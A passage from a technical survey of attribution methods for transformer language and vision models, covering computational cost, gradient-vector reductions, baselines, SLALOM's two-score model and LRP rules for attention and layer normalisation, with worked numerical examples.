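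Checkpointing alone can't help with the attention matrices of a single layer, which take up 1.1 TB at 131,072 tokens. The backward pass has to work in tiles too, as it does in *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *DeltaTrace* runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-text marker. One reverse pass then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. This pass recomputes one layer at a time and rebuilds the attention weights tile by tile, so the extra memory grows only in proportion to sequence length. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the explanations took a total of 11.4 seconds. Memory use peaked at 18.8 GB, of which the model's parameters would account for about 16 GB at 16 bits each.

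### Long answers and long inputs

Language models add further work because their output is a sequence of tokens. If each output token needs its own explanation, explaining a thousand-token response from a reasoning model takes a thousand times as much work as explaining one token. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, avoid this with FlashTrace, which scores the input for a whole span of output in one pass. They report that it is over 130 times as fast as existing methods. DeltaTrace reduces the work similarly by adding up the log-probabilities of all the response's tokens and explaining the sum. On the same 16 examples, Liang and colleagues measured a total time of 12.2 seconds and peak memory use of 21.5 GB for FlashTrace, both slightly more than for their own method.

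*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later one in models that read both images and text, and records the results in a single matrix. This matrix can be used to explain any part of the response, including contributions that passed through intermediate reasoning. Like an attention matrix, it grows with the square of the number of tokens, but there is only one, whereas attention has a separate matrix for every head in every layer.

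The share of relevant tokens these methods find depends on the task. Liang and colleagues hid pieces of information among distractors and let each method select a tenth of the input tokens. When the task was to retrieve two pieces, DeltaTrace recovered 67% of the relevant tokens and FlashTrace 46%. With eight pieces, the figures fell to 14% and 8%.

Perturbation now takes less computation as well. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of leaving out each part of the context in turn, and combines three techniques to do so. It reuses the keys and values of earlier tokens, which later changes can't affect in a model with a causal mask. It runs a smaller model in place of the original. It also searches hierarchically. If a context has 1,024 sentences in 32 groups, leaving out each group takes 32 runs, and leaving out each sentence of the most important group takes another 32, for a total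 of 64 instead of 1,024. The search can miss an important sentence if its group looked unimportant. *TracLLM* (2025) also uses a guided search to reduce the computation that existing methods, including Shapley values, need on long contexts.

An explanation method can even work without extra runs of the model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes an earlier method, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, that needs at least 32 runs to find the important parts of a context. The paper's own method, AT2, learns in advance how to turn attention weights into scores. When used to remove irrelevant passages before the model answers again, it adds much less computation than one forward pass. Reading attention doesn't always require the full matrices either. For a 100-token answer and a context of 131,072 tokens, the answer's own rows take up 0.84 GB per layer, while the full matrices take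 up 1.1 TB.

### Models behind an interface

AtMan, LRP and DeltaTrace need access to a model's gradients, activations or attention scores. People who can reach a model only through an interface, as with most commercial systems, can't use these methods, however much computing power they have. They can only change the prompt and compare the responses, which is simplest if the interface returns probabilities. If it returns only text, and the output is partly random, they may need several responses to each changed prompt. Leaving out sentences or paragraphs instead of tokens keeps the number of requests manageable.

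Liang and colleagues tested three methods that use only a model's outputs, though they tested them on an open model. The first was plain perturbation. The second, ReAGent, uses an auxiliary language model to propose replacement words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that this makes the changed text more natural but adds computation. The third, context length probing, tracks how predictions change as the model receives more of the context. In tasks that required following a chain of variable assignments, these methods recovered 30 to 32% of the relevant tokens, compared with 88% for DeltaTrace. On HotpotQA, where a question depends on several facts, context length probing found all the supporting facts in 65% of cases, compared with 85% for DeltaTrace.

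Another option is to compute the scores on an open model and assume they also hold for the closed one. *AttriBoT* uses its stand-in models in this way to save time. The scores are reliable only to the extent that the two models behave alike, which is hard to check without sending many requests to the closed one.

### A convolutional network of the same size

A convolutional network with as many parameters as a transformer would need the same amount of memory for its weights. Gradient methods would also have to store the activations of every layer, and checkpointing would reduce that storage in the same way. Perturbing the same number of regions would take the same number of passes. On either kind of network, covering a 224 by 224 pixel image one 16 by 16 square at a time takes 196 passes, and scoring every pixel separately would take 50,176.

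For images of this size, the attention matrices are also fairly small. A standard vision transformer with 12 heads and 197 tokens computes about 466,000 attention weights per layer. The first layer of VGG-16, the convolutional classifier from the Grad-CAM experiments, produces 64 maps of 224 by 224 values, or 3.2 million numbers. But doubling an image's height and width makes feature maps four times as large and attention matrices sixteen times as large, and long texts produce far larger attention matrices still.

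Convolutional networks have one real memory advantage, which comes from their layout rather than their size. Grad-CAM needs gradients only back to the last convolutional layer, so it can discard the activations of all earlier layers. Deiseroth and colleagues found that Grad-CAM also used the fewest resources on their transformer, but its explanations were poor.

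## Can each input token be given one score?

Even with unlimited computing power, scoring words would pose problems that scoring pixels does not. A word cannot change by a small amount, so the output has no derivative with respect to it. Gradient methods instead differentiate with respect to the word's embedding, whose entries can vary continuously. This gives one derivative per entry, or 512 per token in the original base transformer, which the method must reduce to a single score. A colour pixel also has several derivatives to combine, but only three, for channels with clear meanings. The entries of an embedding have no such meanings, and *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) gives this as the reason their separate scores are hard to interpret.

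### From a gradient vector to a score

Three common ways to reduce the vector are the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the derivatives, the squared L2 norm, which adds up their squares, and the dot product, which multiplies each derivative by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the results. The dot product is gradient times input, summed over the token. For three tokens with embeddings of only two entries, the results could be:

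| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | Squared L2 norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| B | (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| C | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Each method ranks a different token first. The L1 and L2 norms are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against the output. The mean of the derivatives, which *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares with the L2 norm, keeps the sign, but derivatives of 3 and −3 cancel out. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) counts six versions of the plain gradient method alone, because one can combine the L1 norm, the L2 norm or the mean with either the raw class score or the probability.

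Some of these choices depend on arbitrary features of the network. Suppose someone rotates every embedding by 45 degrees and adds a first layer that rotates them back. The outputs stay the same, but A's gradient becomes (2.12, 2.12) and B's becomes (0, 2.83). A now has the larger L1 norm, 4.24 against 2.83. The squared L2 norm and the dot product do not change.

The dot product also has a clearer interpretation. Before the embedding layer, a token is a list of zeros with a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) points out that the dot product is the derivative with respect to that 1. So it estimates how the output would change if the word's embedding shrank towards zero. However, a longer embedding gives a larger score for the same gradient, and *NormXLogit* (2024) cites evidence that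 rarer words tend to have longer embeddings. The dot product may therefore favour rare words, although these often carry more information.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice matters in practice. The models had to pick the singular or plural form of a verb, so a good explanation should point to the verb's subject. The researchers calculated how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. They tried both norms and reported the better result.

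| Model | Norm of gradient (%) | Dot product (%) | Random scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 77.5 | 29.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 59.2 | 26.2 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.3 | 36.5 | 24.1 |

Both methods start from the same gradient vectors but reduce them to a single score differently. On BERT, this changes the result by 48 percentage points. On Llama, the dot product does slightly better, but neither method is far above chance. Someone explaining a new model would not know in advance which to use.

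### What counts as an absent word?

Integrated gradients also require choosing a baseline. Suppose two tokens have one-entry embeddings, 3 and 2, and the output is the first plus twice the second. With a baseline of zero, the tokens score 3 and 4. If the baseline is a padding token's embedding, say 2, they score 1 and 0. The order reverses even though the model is linear. A token whose embedding equals the baseline always scores zero.

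Choosing a baseline is a problem for images too, since a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero. But a black image is a possible input, whereas a vector of zeros is usually not the embedding of any word, and neither are most points on the path from the baseline to the real text. If a model normalises each vector before its first attention block, halving an embedding hardly changes what that block receives, so part of the path removes little of the word's information. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because the baseline can strongly affect the result and users normally have no correct explanation to tune it against.

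Perturbation methods avoid the path but still need to remove the word. Deleting "film" from "the film was not good" leaves an ungrammatical sentence and moves every later word forward one position, while deleting "not" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the positions, and BERT's training included such tokens, but many generative models were never trained on them. If the output changes, part of the change may be due to the unusual text rather than the loss of the word.

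*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) proposes keeping a token's position but treating the token as unknown. The method compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when that position could hold any token in the vocabulary. Suppose only three words could fill the position, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 given the rest of the prompt, and the probabilities of the response after these words are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. With the word unknown, the response has a probability of $0.5\times0.8+0.3\times0.1+0.2\times0.2=0.47$. If the prompt contains the first word, that word has raised the probability from 0.47 to 0.8.

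Weighting each possible word by its probability given the rest of the prompt keeps odd sentences from affecting the average much, but it also changes what the score means. If the rest of the prompt makes a word almost certain, as with "of" in "the United States of America", treating it as unknown changes almost nothing, and the word scores near zero however heavily the network relies on it. Computing the average exactly would also take one run for every word in the vocabulary, at every position.

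None of these difficulties is specific to transformers. A convolutional network that reads text also has an embedding layer, and its users face the same choices. A vision transformer takes pixels as input, so the derivative with respect to each pixel exists, as it does in a convolutional network.

### Pieces of words and images

People often want scores for units other than tokens, such as whole words. If a tokenizer splits "empowers" into "em" and "powers", the word's score has to combine the scores of the two pieces. Arras and colleagues chose the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm of the gradient because the pieces' scores can be added to give the word's score. This doesn't work for the ordinary L2 norm. If the gradients of the two pieces have lengths 3 and 4, the gradient of the whole word, which contains the entries of both, has length 5 rather than 7. The squares do add up, since 9 plus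 16 is 25. Scores from deletion need not add up either, because the effect of removing both pieces together can differ from the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

Tokenizers also complicate comparisons between models. In the verb test, random scores found the subject 8% of the time for BERT but 24 to 28% for GPT-2 and Llama. Arras and colleagues attribute the generally lower results on BERT to its tokenizer, which probably produced longer inputs. An accuracy of 30% would therefore be well above chance for BERT but close to chance for GPT-2 and Llama.

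For images, a method that scores tokens can't distinguish anything smaller than a patch. If a patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains both a cat's ear and the wall behind it, the two get one score. Gradient methods can score individual pixels, but when Deiseroth and colleagues tried this with gradient times input, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, the pixel scores did worse than scores for whole tokens. They used token scores for every method in their comparison for this reason.

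### Redundant tokens

Removing one token at a time fails when others carry the same information, which is why AtMan suppresses similar patches together. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. When AtMan suppresses patch $i$, it multiplies the attention scores of every patch $k$ by

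$$m_k=\begin{cases}1-f\,s_{ik} & \text{if } s_{ik}\ge 0.7\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the similarity of the two patches and $f$ is again 0.9. A patch with a similarity of 0.8 to the chosen one has its scores reduced to 28% of their size, while one with a similarity of 0.6 keeps its scores unchanged.

AtMan works only to the extent that tokens with similar embeddings carry redundant information. It calculates the similarities once, at the embedding layer. Deiseroth and colleagues explain that this works well for MAGMA, their image model, because its image encoder comes from CLIP, whose training gives related content similar embeddings. The assumption can fail for text. "Born in Paris" and "a French citizen" may support the same answer despite having different words, while two occurrences of "not" can have the same embedding but reverse the meaning of different clauses.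 AtMan also gives each patch a score that measures the effect of suppressing a whole group, so two patches with the same neighbours will get similar scores even if the model relies mainly on one of them.

Convolutional networks have the same problem with redundancy, because covering a panda's ear with a grey square leaves the rest of the panda in the image.

### Averages and sums

A more fundamental objection applies to transformers in particular. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that a single score per token can't describe a transformer properly, however one calculates it. Many explanation methods treat the model, at least implicitly, as additive:

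$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(t_i)$$

In this analysis, $F$ is the log odds of a class, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative. Each token $t_i$ adds a weight, which may depend on its position, and $b$ is a constant. LIME fits a linear model of this kind. Readers may interpret other scores the same way, expecting that removing a word with a score of 2 will lower the output by 2.

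The proof considers texts that repeat a single word. Suppose the word "perfect" appears $k$ times in a transformer without positional embeddings. All copies have the same embedding and therefore the same query, key and value, so every attention score is the same. Softmax then gives each copy a weight of $1/k$, and the attention output is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,v=v$$

which doesn't depend on $k$. If the value vector carries a contribution of 1.5, one copy gives 1.5, and two copies give $0.5\times1.5+0.5\times1.5=1.5$. An additive model with a weight of 1.5 would give 3.0. The skip connection adds the same embedding in both cases, and the feed-forward block turns equal inputs into equal outputs. All tokens therefore enter the next layer with identical vectors, and the argument repeats for every layer. It also holds for each head separately, and for models with a causal mask, where the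 token at position $i$ averages $i$ identical values. The only additive functions such a transformer can represent are constants and functions of the first token alone.

Leemann and colleagues then tested real models, with positional embeddings included. They generated texts from ten words with known weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 to predict labels drawn from the resulting log odds. When they repeated "perfect", the transformers' output stayed almost constant, while the output of ordinary fully connected networks roughly followed the correct line. The SHAP score for each copy of "perfect" should have been 1.5, but on BERT and GPT-2 the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

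A four-layer BERT model output 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", so an additive model would have to give the word a weight of 2.5 in first position and 0 in second. BERT output −2.6 for "worst", so the additive model would also have to give −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT's output for that phrase was 0.0, close to the average of its outputs for the two words.

### How far does the proof reach?

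The proof leaves out two features of practical models, and either would let a transformer get around it in principle. The first is the classification token, which BERT always places before the text and from which it reads the result. Suppose this token gives equal attention to itself and to all $n$ words. Let a word with weight $w$ have the value $(w,0)$, and let the classification token have the value $(0,1)$. If $S$ is the sum of the word weights, the attention output is

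$$\left(\frac{S}{n+1},\ \frac{1}{n+1}\right)$$

Dividing the first entry by the second gives $S$, the output of the additive model. With one "perfect", the entries are 0.75 and 0.5, so $S = 0.75/0.5 = 1.5$. With two, they are 1 and 1/3, so $S = 3$. A feed-forward block can't divide exactly, but if it is wide enough, it can approximate the division as closely as desired for texts up to a fixed length.

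Positional embeddings offer another way. In GPT-2, the position of the last token gives the text's length, so a feed-forward block could multiply the average by that length. Leemann and colleagues accept that positions could reveal the length in theory. They argue that a network of realistic size still couldn't reverse the softmax for every possible text, because the number of texts grows exponentially with length. But the network would need only one approximate division or multiplication, not a separate answer for each text. The proof is correct for the simplified transformer, but only the experiments support the claim for real ones.

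The test with repeated words is also quite extreme. "Perfect" made up a twentieth of the words in the training texts, so five random words would all be "perfect" about once in 3.2 million draws, and each model trained on only 25,000 samples. A fairer test used 10,000 new texts like the training texts. Leemann and colleagues fitted a linear model to the outputs of twelve transformers and found mean squared errors between 0.20 and 0.51. Their own alternative had errors between 0.07 and 0.28 and was more accurate in all twelve cases. But the word weights imply that the true log odds had a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs varied about as much, even the linear model missed less than a tenth of the variation. These transformers were not additive, but an additive model may have described them fairly well on ordinary texts.

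The additive model with a separate weight for each position did worse than the linear model, with errors of up to 0.72. We can learn little about transformers from this, because the linear model is a special case of the additive one. The additive model probably fitted the data less well because it had 300 weights to estimate instead of ten.

The proof also depends on texts having different lengths. With exactly 196 image patches, an average is the sum divided by 196, so a simplified vision transformer with equal attention weights can represent an additive function of its patches. Convolutional networks have the same limitation if they accept inputs of varying size and use global average pooling, which replaces each final feature map with its average. With filters one token wide, such a network gives the same output for "perfect" and "perfect perfect". Wider filters make a difference only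 at the edges of the text. The limitation therefore comes from averaging rather than from softmax or attention. However, softmax makes the attention weights depend on the input, so real transformers are non-additive at a fixed length too.

Most explanation methods don't claim that a model is additive for every input. A trained convolutional classifier isn't additive in its pixels either, yet a gradient correctly describes its response to very small changes. LIME and Shapley values summarise how a model behaves on versions of one particular text. Assume that the BERT model above gives 0 for an empty review. Each word in "perfect perfect" then gets a Shapley value of 1.25, because it adds 2.5 to the output if it is added first and nothing if it is added second. These values are correct averages, and they add up to the output. But they don't predict what happens when one word is removed, because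 the output stays at 2.5 instead of falling to 1.25.

### Two scores for each token

Leemann and colleagues propose describing each token with two numbers. In their model, SLALOM, a token's value $v$ is the output it would produce alone, and its importance $s$ determines its weight among other tokens:

$$F(t)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

This is a simplified attention head with one number as the value of each token. We can find the values by running the model on single words, then find the importances by running it on pairs. For the BERT model above, "perfect" has a value of 2.5 and "worst" −2.6. The output of 0.0 for the pair means that "perfect" has a weight of $2.6/5.1$, or about 0.51, so the two words are about equally important. In principle, a vocabulary of $m$ words requires only $2m-1$ runs of the model.

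That minimal procedure is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues use 5,000 runs and choose the scores that best fit the outputs. A fast version runs the model on random pairs of words from the text, while a more accurate one deletes up to five random words at a time. In a film review, the model's output for "the" alone was positive, but the word's importance was so low that almost any other word could outweigh it. A single score would not distinguish such a word from one with no effect in any context.

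The accurate version of SLALOM predicted the effect of deleting up to ten words with 70% less error than the next best method, a form of LRP. This is SLALOM's strongest result, although the test resembles the data used to fit it. LRP computes its scores in one pass, without fitting them to deletions. LIME does fit its scores to deletions, but its predictions were still less accurate than SLALOM's.

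SLALOM improved word rankings less. Leemann and colleagues combined its two scores into one, deleted the highest-ranked words first, and measured the average fall in the output. On film reviews, SLALOM's accurate version scored 0.866, SHAP 0.868, LRP 0.850 and LIME 0.731. On restaurant reviews, the accurate version scored only 0.687, while the fast version scored 0.801, LRP 0.788 and SHAP 0.854. Explaining one text took 0.02 seconds with LRP, 2.0 with the fast version, 3.8 with the accurate version and 11.6 with SHAP. Most of these experiments used small models with two or six layers.

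The way Leemann and colleagues combine the two scores has a flaw. They rank tokens by $v(t_i)\,e^{s(t_i)}$, but their own derivation shows that the output changes with the presence of token $i$ at a rate of

$$\alpha_i\,\big(v(t_i)-F\big)$$

The two rankings can differ because the simpler formula leaves out the output $F$. Suppose one token has a value of 3 and a weight of 0.2, and another has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.8, so the output is 2.2. The simpler formula ranks the second token higher. But removing the first token lowers the output to 2, while removing the second raises it to 3, because the second token's value, though positive, is below the average.

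SLALOM also fits some models better than others. Leemann and colleagues compared its importance scores for restaurant reviews with the words that people had marked as relevant, using a measure on which 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.712 for BLOOM, a transformer with 7.1 billion parameters, but only 0.437 for Mamba, a language model without attention. SLALOM's value scores agreed better for Mamba, at 0.615.

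A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest values, so if "never" and "fails" are both negative on their own, SLALOM must give "never fails" a negative score. The phrase is praise, and a transformer with several layers can give it a positive score because later layers can combine information from both words. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

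### Scores for combinations

An interaction score measures what two tokens do together beyond what each does alone. For tokens $i$ and $j$, with everything else in the text left unchanged, it is

$$I_{ij}=f(\text{both})-f(i)-f(j)+f(\text{neither})$$

Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 when the input contains neither "never" nor "fails", −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and 2 with both. The interaction between the words is $2-(-1)-(-2)+0=5$. Their Shapley values are 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails", so each word appears mildly positive, although each is negative alone. *SPEX* (2025) uses these two words to show what single-token scores miss.

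A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. According to *SPEX*, the computation in common interaction methods grows at least as fast as $n^d$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the size of the largest group. The method in *SPEX* can handle longer inputs because it looks for a small number of influential interactions instead of scoring every group. It works only if a few combinations account for most of the output. Its units can also be sentences or image patches, and the definition of an interaction applies equally to a convolutional network.

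*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) builds pair scores on AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues adapted from LRP for transformers. Each pair of tokens gets two scores, one for each direction. The experiments use eight Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and short prompts, such as a question about whether a recipe suits a vegan guest. They measure how many of the pairs that people marked as belonging together are among the highest-scoring pairs.

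Ordinary AttnLRP doesn't score pairs, so comparing it with a method that does requires combining its single-token scores. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* adds the two tokens' scores and takes the absolute value of the sum. Two tokens with scores of 4 and −4 therefore get 0 and rank at the bottom, whereas adding their absolute values would give 8 and rank them near the top. The paper uses the signed sum deliberately, because single-token scores are least informative when they cancel. The test therefore illustrates well what pair scores can add, but it puts the single-token method at a disadvantage. The marked pairs also record which words people connect, and the model may have combined others.

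## Why is relevance hard to pass back through an attention block?

The pair scores just described build on AttnLRP, which passes relevance back through a transformer one operation at a time. The basic LRP rule is enough for a layer with fixed weights, because each input contributes its activation times a constant. An attention block also multiplies values by weights it computes, divides a fixed total of weight among the tokens, and normalises its vectors. A skip connection then adds the block's input to its output. These operations can make relevance double, vanish or grow out of proportion. Researchers have found ways to handle all of these problems, but their methods can give different answers about which tokens mattered.

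### Both factors claim the whole product

Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4. It adds 2 to the head's output, and this contribution has a relevance of 2. The basic rule multiplies each factor by the derivative of the product with respect to that factor. For the weight, this gives $0.5\times4=2$, and for the value, $4\times0.5=2$. Each factor receives the full relevance, so the total grows from 2 to 4.

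Chefer and colleagues state the general result as a lemma. Let $u$ and $v$ be two arrays that both depend on the input, and let the layer combine them into outputs $L_i$ with relevances $R_i$. The rule gives element $j$ of $u$ the relevance

$$R_j^u=\sum_i u_j\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial u_j}\,\frac{R_i}{L_i}$$

and treats $v$ in the same way. If the layer adds the arrays, the relevances of $u$ and $v$ sum to the relevance of the output. If it multiplies them as matrices, in general they don't. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the total then roughly doubles. Attention contains two such products, one between queries and keys and one between weights and values.

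### Raising one score lowers the other weights

Softmax adds a further complication, even in a head with two tokens. Suppose token A is the number 2 and token B is the number 1. Each number serves as both the token's attention score and its value, and the query is fixed at 1. Softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is $0.73\times2+0.27\times1=1.73$.

If $p_i$ is the weight of token $x_i$ and $y$ is the output, the derivative is

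$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}=p_i+p_i\,(x_i-y)$$

The first term is the effect through the token's value, and the second is the effect through the attention weights. A larger attention score for token A shifts weight towards a value above the average, which adds 0.20 to its derivative. A larger attention score for token B shifts weight towards a value below the average, which subtracts 0.20. The derivatives are therefore 0.93 for A and 0.07 for B. Multiplying each derivative by its token gives the relevance scores in the first row below.

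| Method | Token A | Token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.86 | 0.07 | 1.93 |
| Attention weights frozen | 1.46 | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| Removing the token | 0.73 | −0.27 | 0.46 |
| Setting the token to zero | 1.00 | −0.03 | 0.97 |

The second row holds the attention weights constant and multiplies each by its token. The third shows how much the output falls when one token is missing and the other receives all the weight. Removing token B raises the output to 2, so B's score is negative. The last row keeps the token but sets it to zero, so the token still receives some weight because $e^0=1$.

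The methods disagree even about whether token B has a positive or negative effect, because they measure different things. Freezing the weights shows how the head combined the tokens into its output, the gradient shows how the output responds to tiny changes, and removal shows what the head would have done without the token. If a head with no tokens outputs zero, the Shapley values are 1.37 for A and 0.37 for B. B's value is positive because Shapley values also count what B adds when A is absent.

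### How much relevance the gradient adds

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated the error in the total for a general attention head. Let $x$ stand for the tokens that supply keys and values, $q$ for their attention scores, $y_j$ for the output at query $j$, and $f$ for the output of the whole network. The total relevance of the head's inputs, including the tokens that supply the queries, is $\mathcal R_{\text{in}}$, and that of its outputs is $\mathcal R_{\text{out}}$. With gradient times input, the two differ by

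$$\mathcal R_{\text{in}}-\mathcal R_{\text{out}}=2\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}\right)^{\top}\mathrm{Cov}_j(x,q)$$

The covariance measures whether tokens with higher attention scores also tend to have higher values, using the attention weights as probabilities. In the example it is $0.73\times0.27\approx0.20$, so the two tokens' relevance adds up to 0.20 more than the output. If the query also counts as an input, it receives another 0.20, which brings the total relevance to 2.12, compared with an output of 1.73.

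The covariance is zero when the head gives all its weight to one token or when all the scores are equal. Otherwise it can easily differ from zero, since the scores and values come from the same tokens. A positive covariance can make a head look more important than it is, and a negative one can make it look less important.

Ali and colleagues state this result under the assumption that the scores and tokens both average zero under the attention weights, but the result doesn't need it. Taken literally, the assumption would make every output of the head zero, because the output is that weighted average of the tokens. The general equation in their appendix contains two terms, $\mathbb E[(q-\mathbb E[q])\,x]$ and $\mathbb E[q\,(x-\mathbb E[x])]$, and each equals the covariance whatever the averages are. The equation holds in the example above, which has an average of 1.73.

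### Layer normalisation removes the scale

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and the gradient-times-input scores add up to the output exactly. Doubling the input to layer normalisation leaves its output unchanged, because the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation both double. Since the output doesn't change along the line from zero through the input, its slope in that direction is zero, and so the gradient-times-input scores add up to zero.

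For example, the vector (3, 2, −2) has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.16, so the first entry of the normalised vector is 0.93. For this entry, gradient times input gives the three inputs scores of 0.53, −0.44 and −0.09. The individual scores are not small, but they sum to zero instead of 0.93, so they no longer show how the output divides among the inputs.

In practice, software adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to prevent division by zero. Ali and colleagues show that the total relevance then shrinks to

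$$\mathcal R_{\text{in}}=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\,\mathcal R_{\text{out}}$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, gradient times input keeps about a millionth of the total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues use these values as typical but report a loss of 99%, while the formula gives 99.9999%.

Some relevance can bypass a normalisation layer through a skip connection, so the scores at a transformer's input don't necessarily add up to zero despite the loss. But their sum can be far from the output. Ali and colleagues compared the two for a transformer that classifies handwritten digits, and found that the sum of the gradient-times-input scores almost moved in the opposite direction to the output.

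This particular loss comes from normalising each input by its own statistics, not from attention. Batch normalisation in a trained convolutional network avoids the loss because it divides by a stored number, but it would have the same problem if it divided by the standard deviation of the current input.

### Large scores that cancel

Adding two arrays conserves relevance, but the scores can still become very large. Chefer and colleagues give an example in which a skip connection carries $e^a$ and the block beside it outputs $1-e^a$. Their sum is 1 and has a relevance of 1. The basic rule gives the skip connection a relevance of $e^a$ and the block a relevance of $1-e^a$. For $a=10$, these are about 22,026 and −22,025.

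The two large scores may largely cancel if the block computed its output from the same token that the skip connection carries, because they meet again at that token. If the block's output came from other tokens, the scores can survive to the input and spoil the explanation, with one token strongly positive and others strongly negative. Rounding errors also matter more when a calculation depends on the difference between two large numbers.

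Many convolutional networks also have skip connections, so this problem is not unique to transformers. Chefer and colleagues mention it alongside activation functions such as GELU, whose negative outputs make opposite contributions more likely.

### Chefer's propagation rules

For linear layers, Chefer and colleagues keep only positive contributions, where an activation and its weight have the same sign. This extends the positive LRP rule to activations that may themselves be negative. For additions and matrix products, they first calculate relevances with the basic rule and then rescale them. If $S_u$ and $S_v$ are the total relevances of the two arrays and $R$ is the total relevance of the output, the normalised relevance of element $j$ of $u$ is

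$$\bar R_j^u=R_j^u\,\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,\frac{R}{S_u}$$

The corresponding formula applies to $v$. The two arrays' totals now add up to $R$, and if $R$ is positive, each total is between 0 and $R$.

In the skip-connection example, the rescaling turns 22,026 and −22,025 into about 0.5 each. That removes the huge numbers, but it also turns strong evidence against the output into evidence for it. The rule also doesn't limit individual scores within an array. If $u$ contains scores of 100 and −99.5, and $v$ has a total of 0.5, the rule changes none of the scores because the two totals already add up to 1.

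For a matrix product, the scores in each array sum to $R$ before the rescaling, so the formula halves every score. The full method then multiplies each attention weight's relevance by that weight's gradient, discards negative results and averages over the heads. Finally, it multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as attention rollout does.

Chefer and colleagues' method did much better than ordinary LRP on a vision transformer. In the masking test described earlier, which masks the most relevant pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve was 17.0% for their method and 41.9% for ordinary LRP, where smaller is better. When the least relevant pixels were masked first, where larger is better, the figures were 54.2% and 43.5%. Ordinary LRP's area was almost the same in both orders, so its ranking of the pixels made little difference to accuracy.

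The normalisation's contribution is less clear, because none of the three simplified versions that Chefer and colleagues tested removed it. One version used only the attention layer closest to the output and still achieved areas of 18.0% and 52.4%. Propagating through the earlier layers therefore added little on this test.

### Treating weights as constants

Ali and colleagues take a simpler approach, treating the attention weights as constants during the backward pass so that all relevance goes to the values. They do the same with the standard deviation in layer normalisation. Both operations then become linear, and the basic LRP rule conserves relevance through them. In the normalisation example above, the scores for the vector (3, 2, −2) become 0.93, −0.31 and 0.31, which add up to the output of 0.93.

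This repair needs very little code. Programming libraries can mark a number as constant for the backward pass without changing the forward pass, and ordinary gradient times input then produces the new scores. The repair also saves some computation. On short film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for unmodified gradient times input.

They tested each change separately. They replaced every token in a text with a placeholder, put the original tokens back from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the correct class's probability curve. A larger area means a better ranking.

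| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| Normalisation frozen | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement came from freezing the normalisation. Freezing only the attention weights brought small gains on two of these datasets and made the result slightly worse on long film reviews. In these models, the normalisation's division by a standard deviation harmed the explanations more than query-key-value attention did, although attention gets most of the blame.

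Freezing the attention weights gives no relevance to queries and keys, although they determine which values reach the output. In the head above, raising the query from 1 to 2 increases the scores to 4 and 2 and the output from 1.73 to 1.88, yet the query's relevance is zero. In a real model, a word in a question may determine which sentence a head takes information from. If the word influences the answer only in this way, freezing the weights leaves its influence out of the explanation.

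### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys as well. They divide the relevance of each product equally between its factors. If $O_{jp}$ is entry $p$ of the output for token $j$, $A_{ji}$ is the attention weight on token $i$ and $V_{ip}$ is the matching entry of its value, then the weight receives

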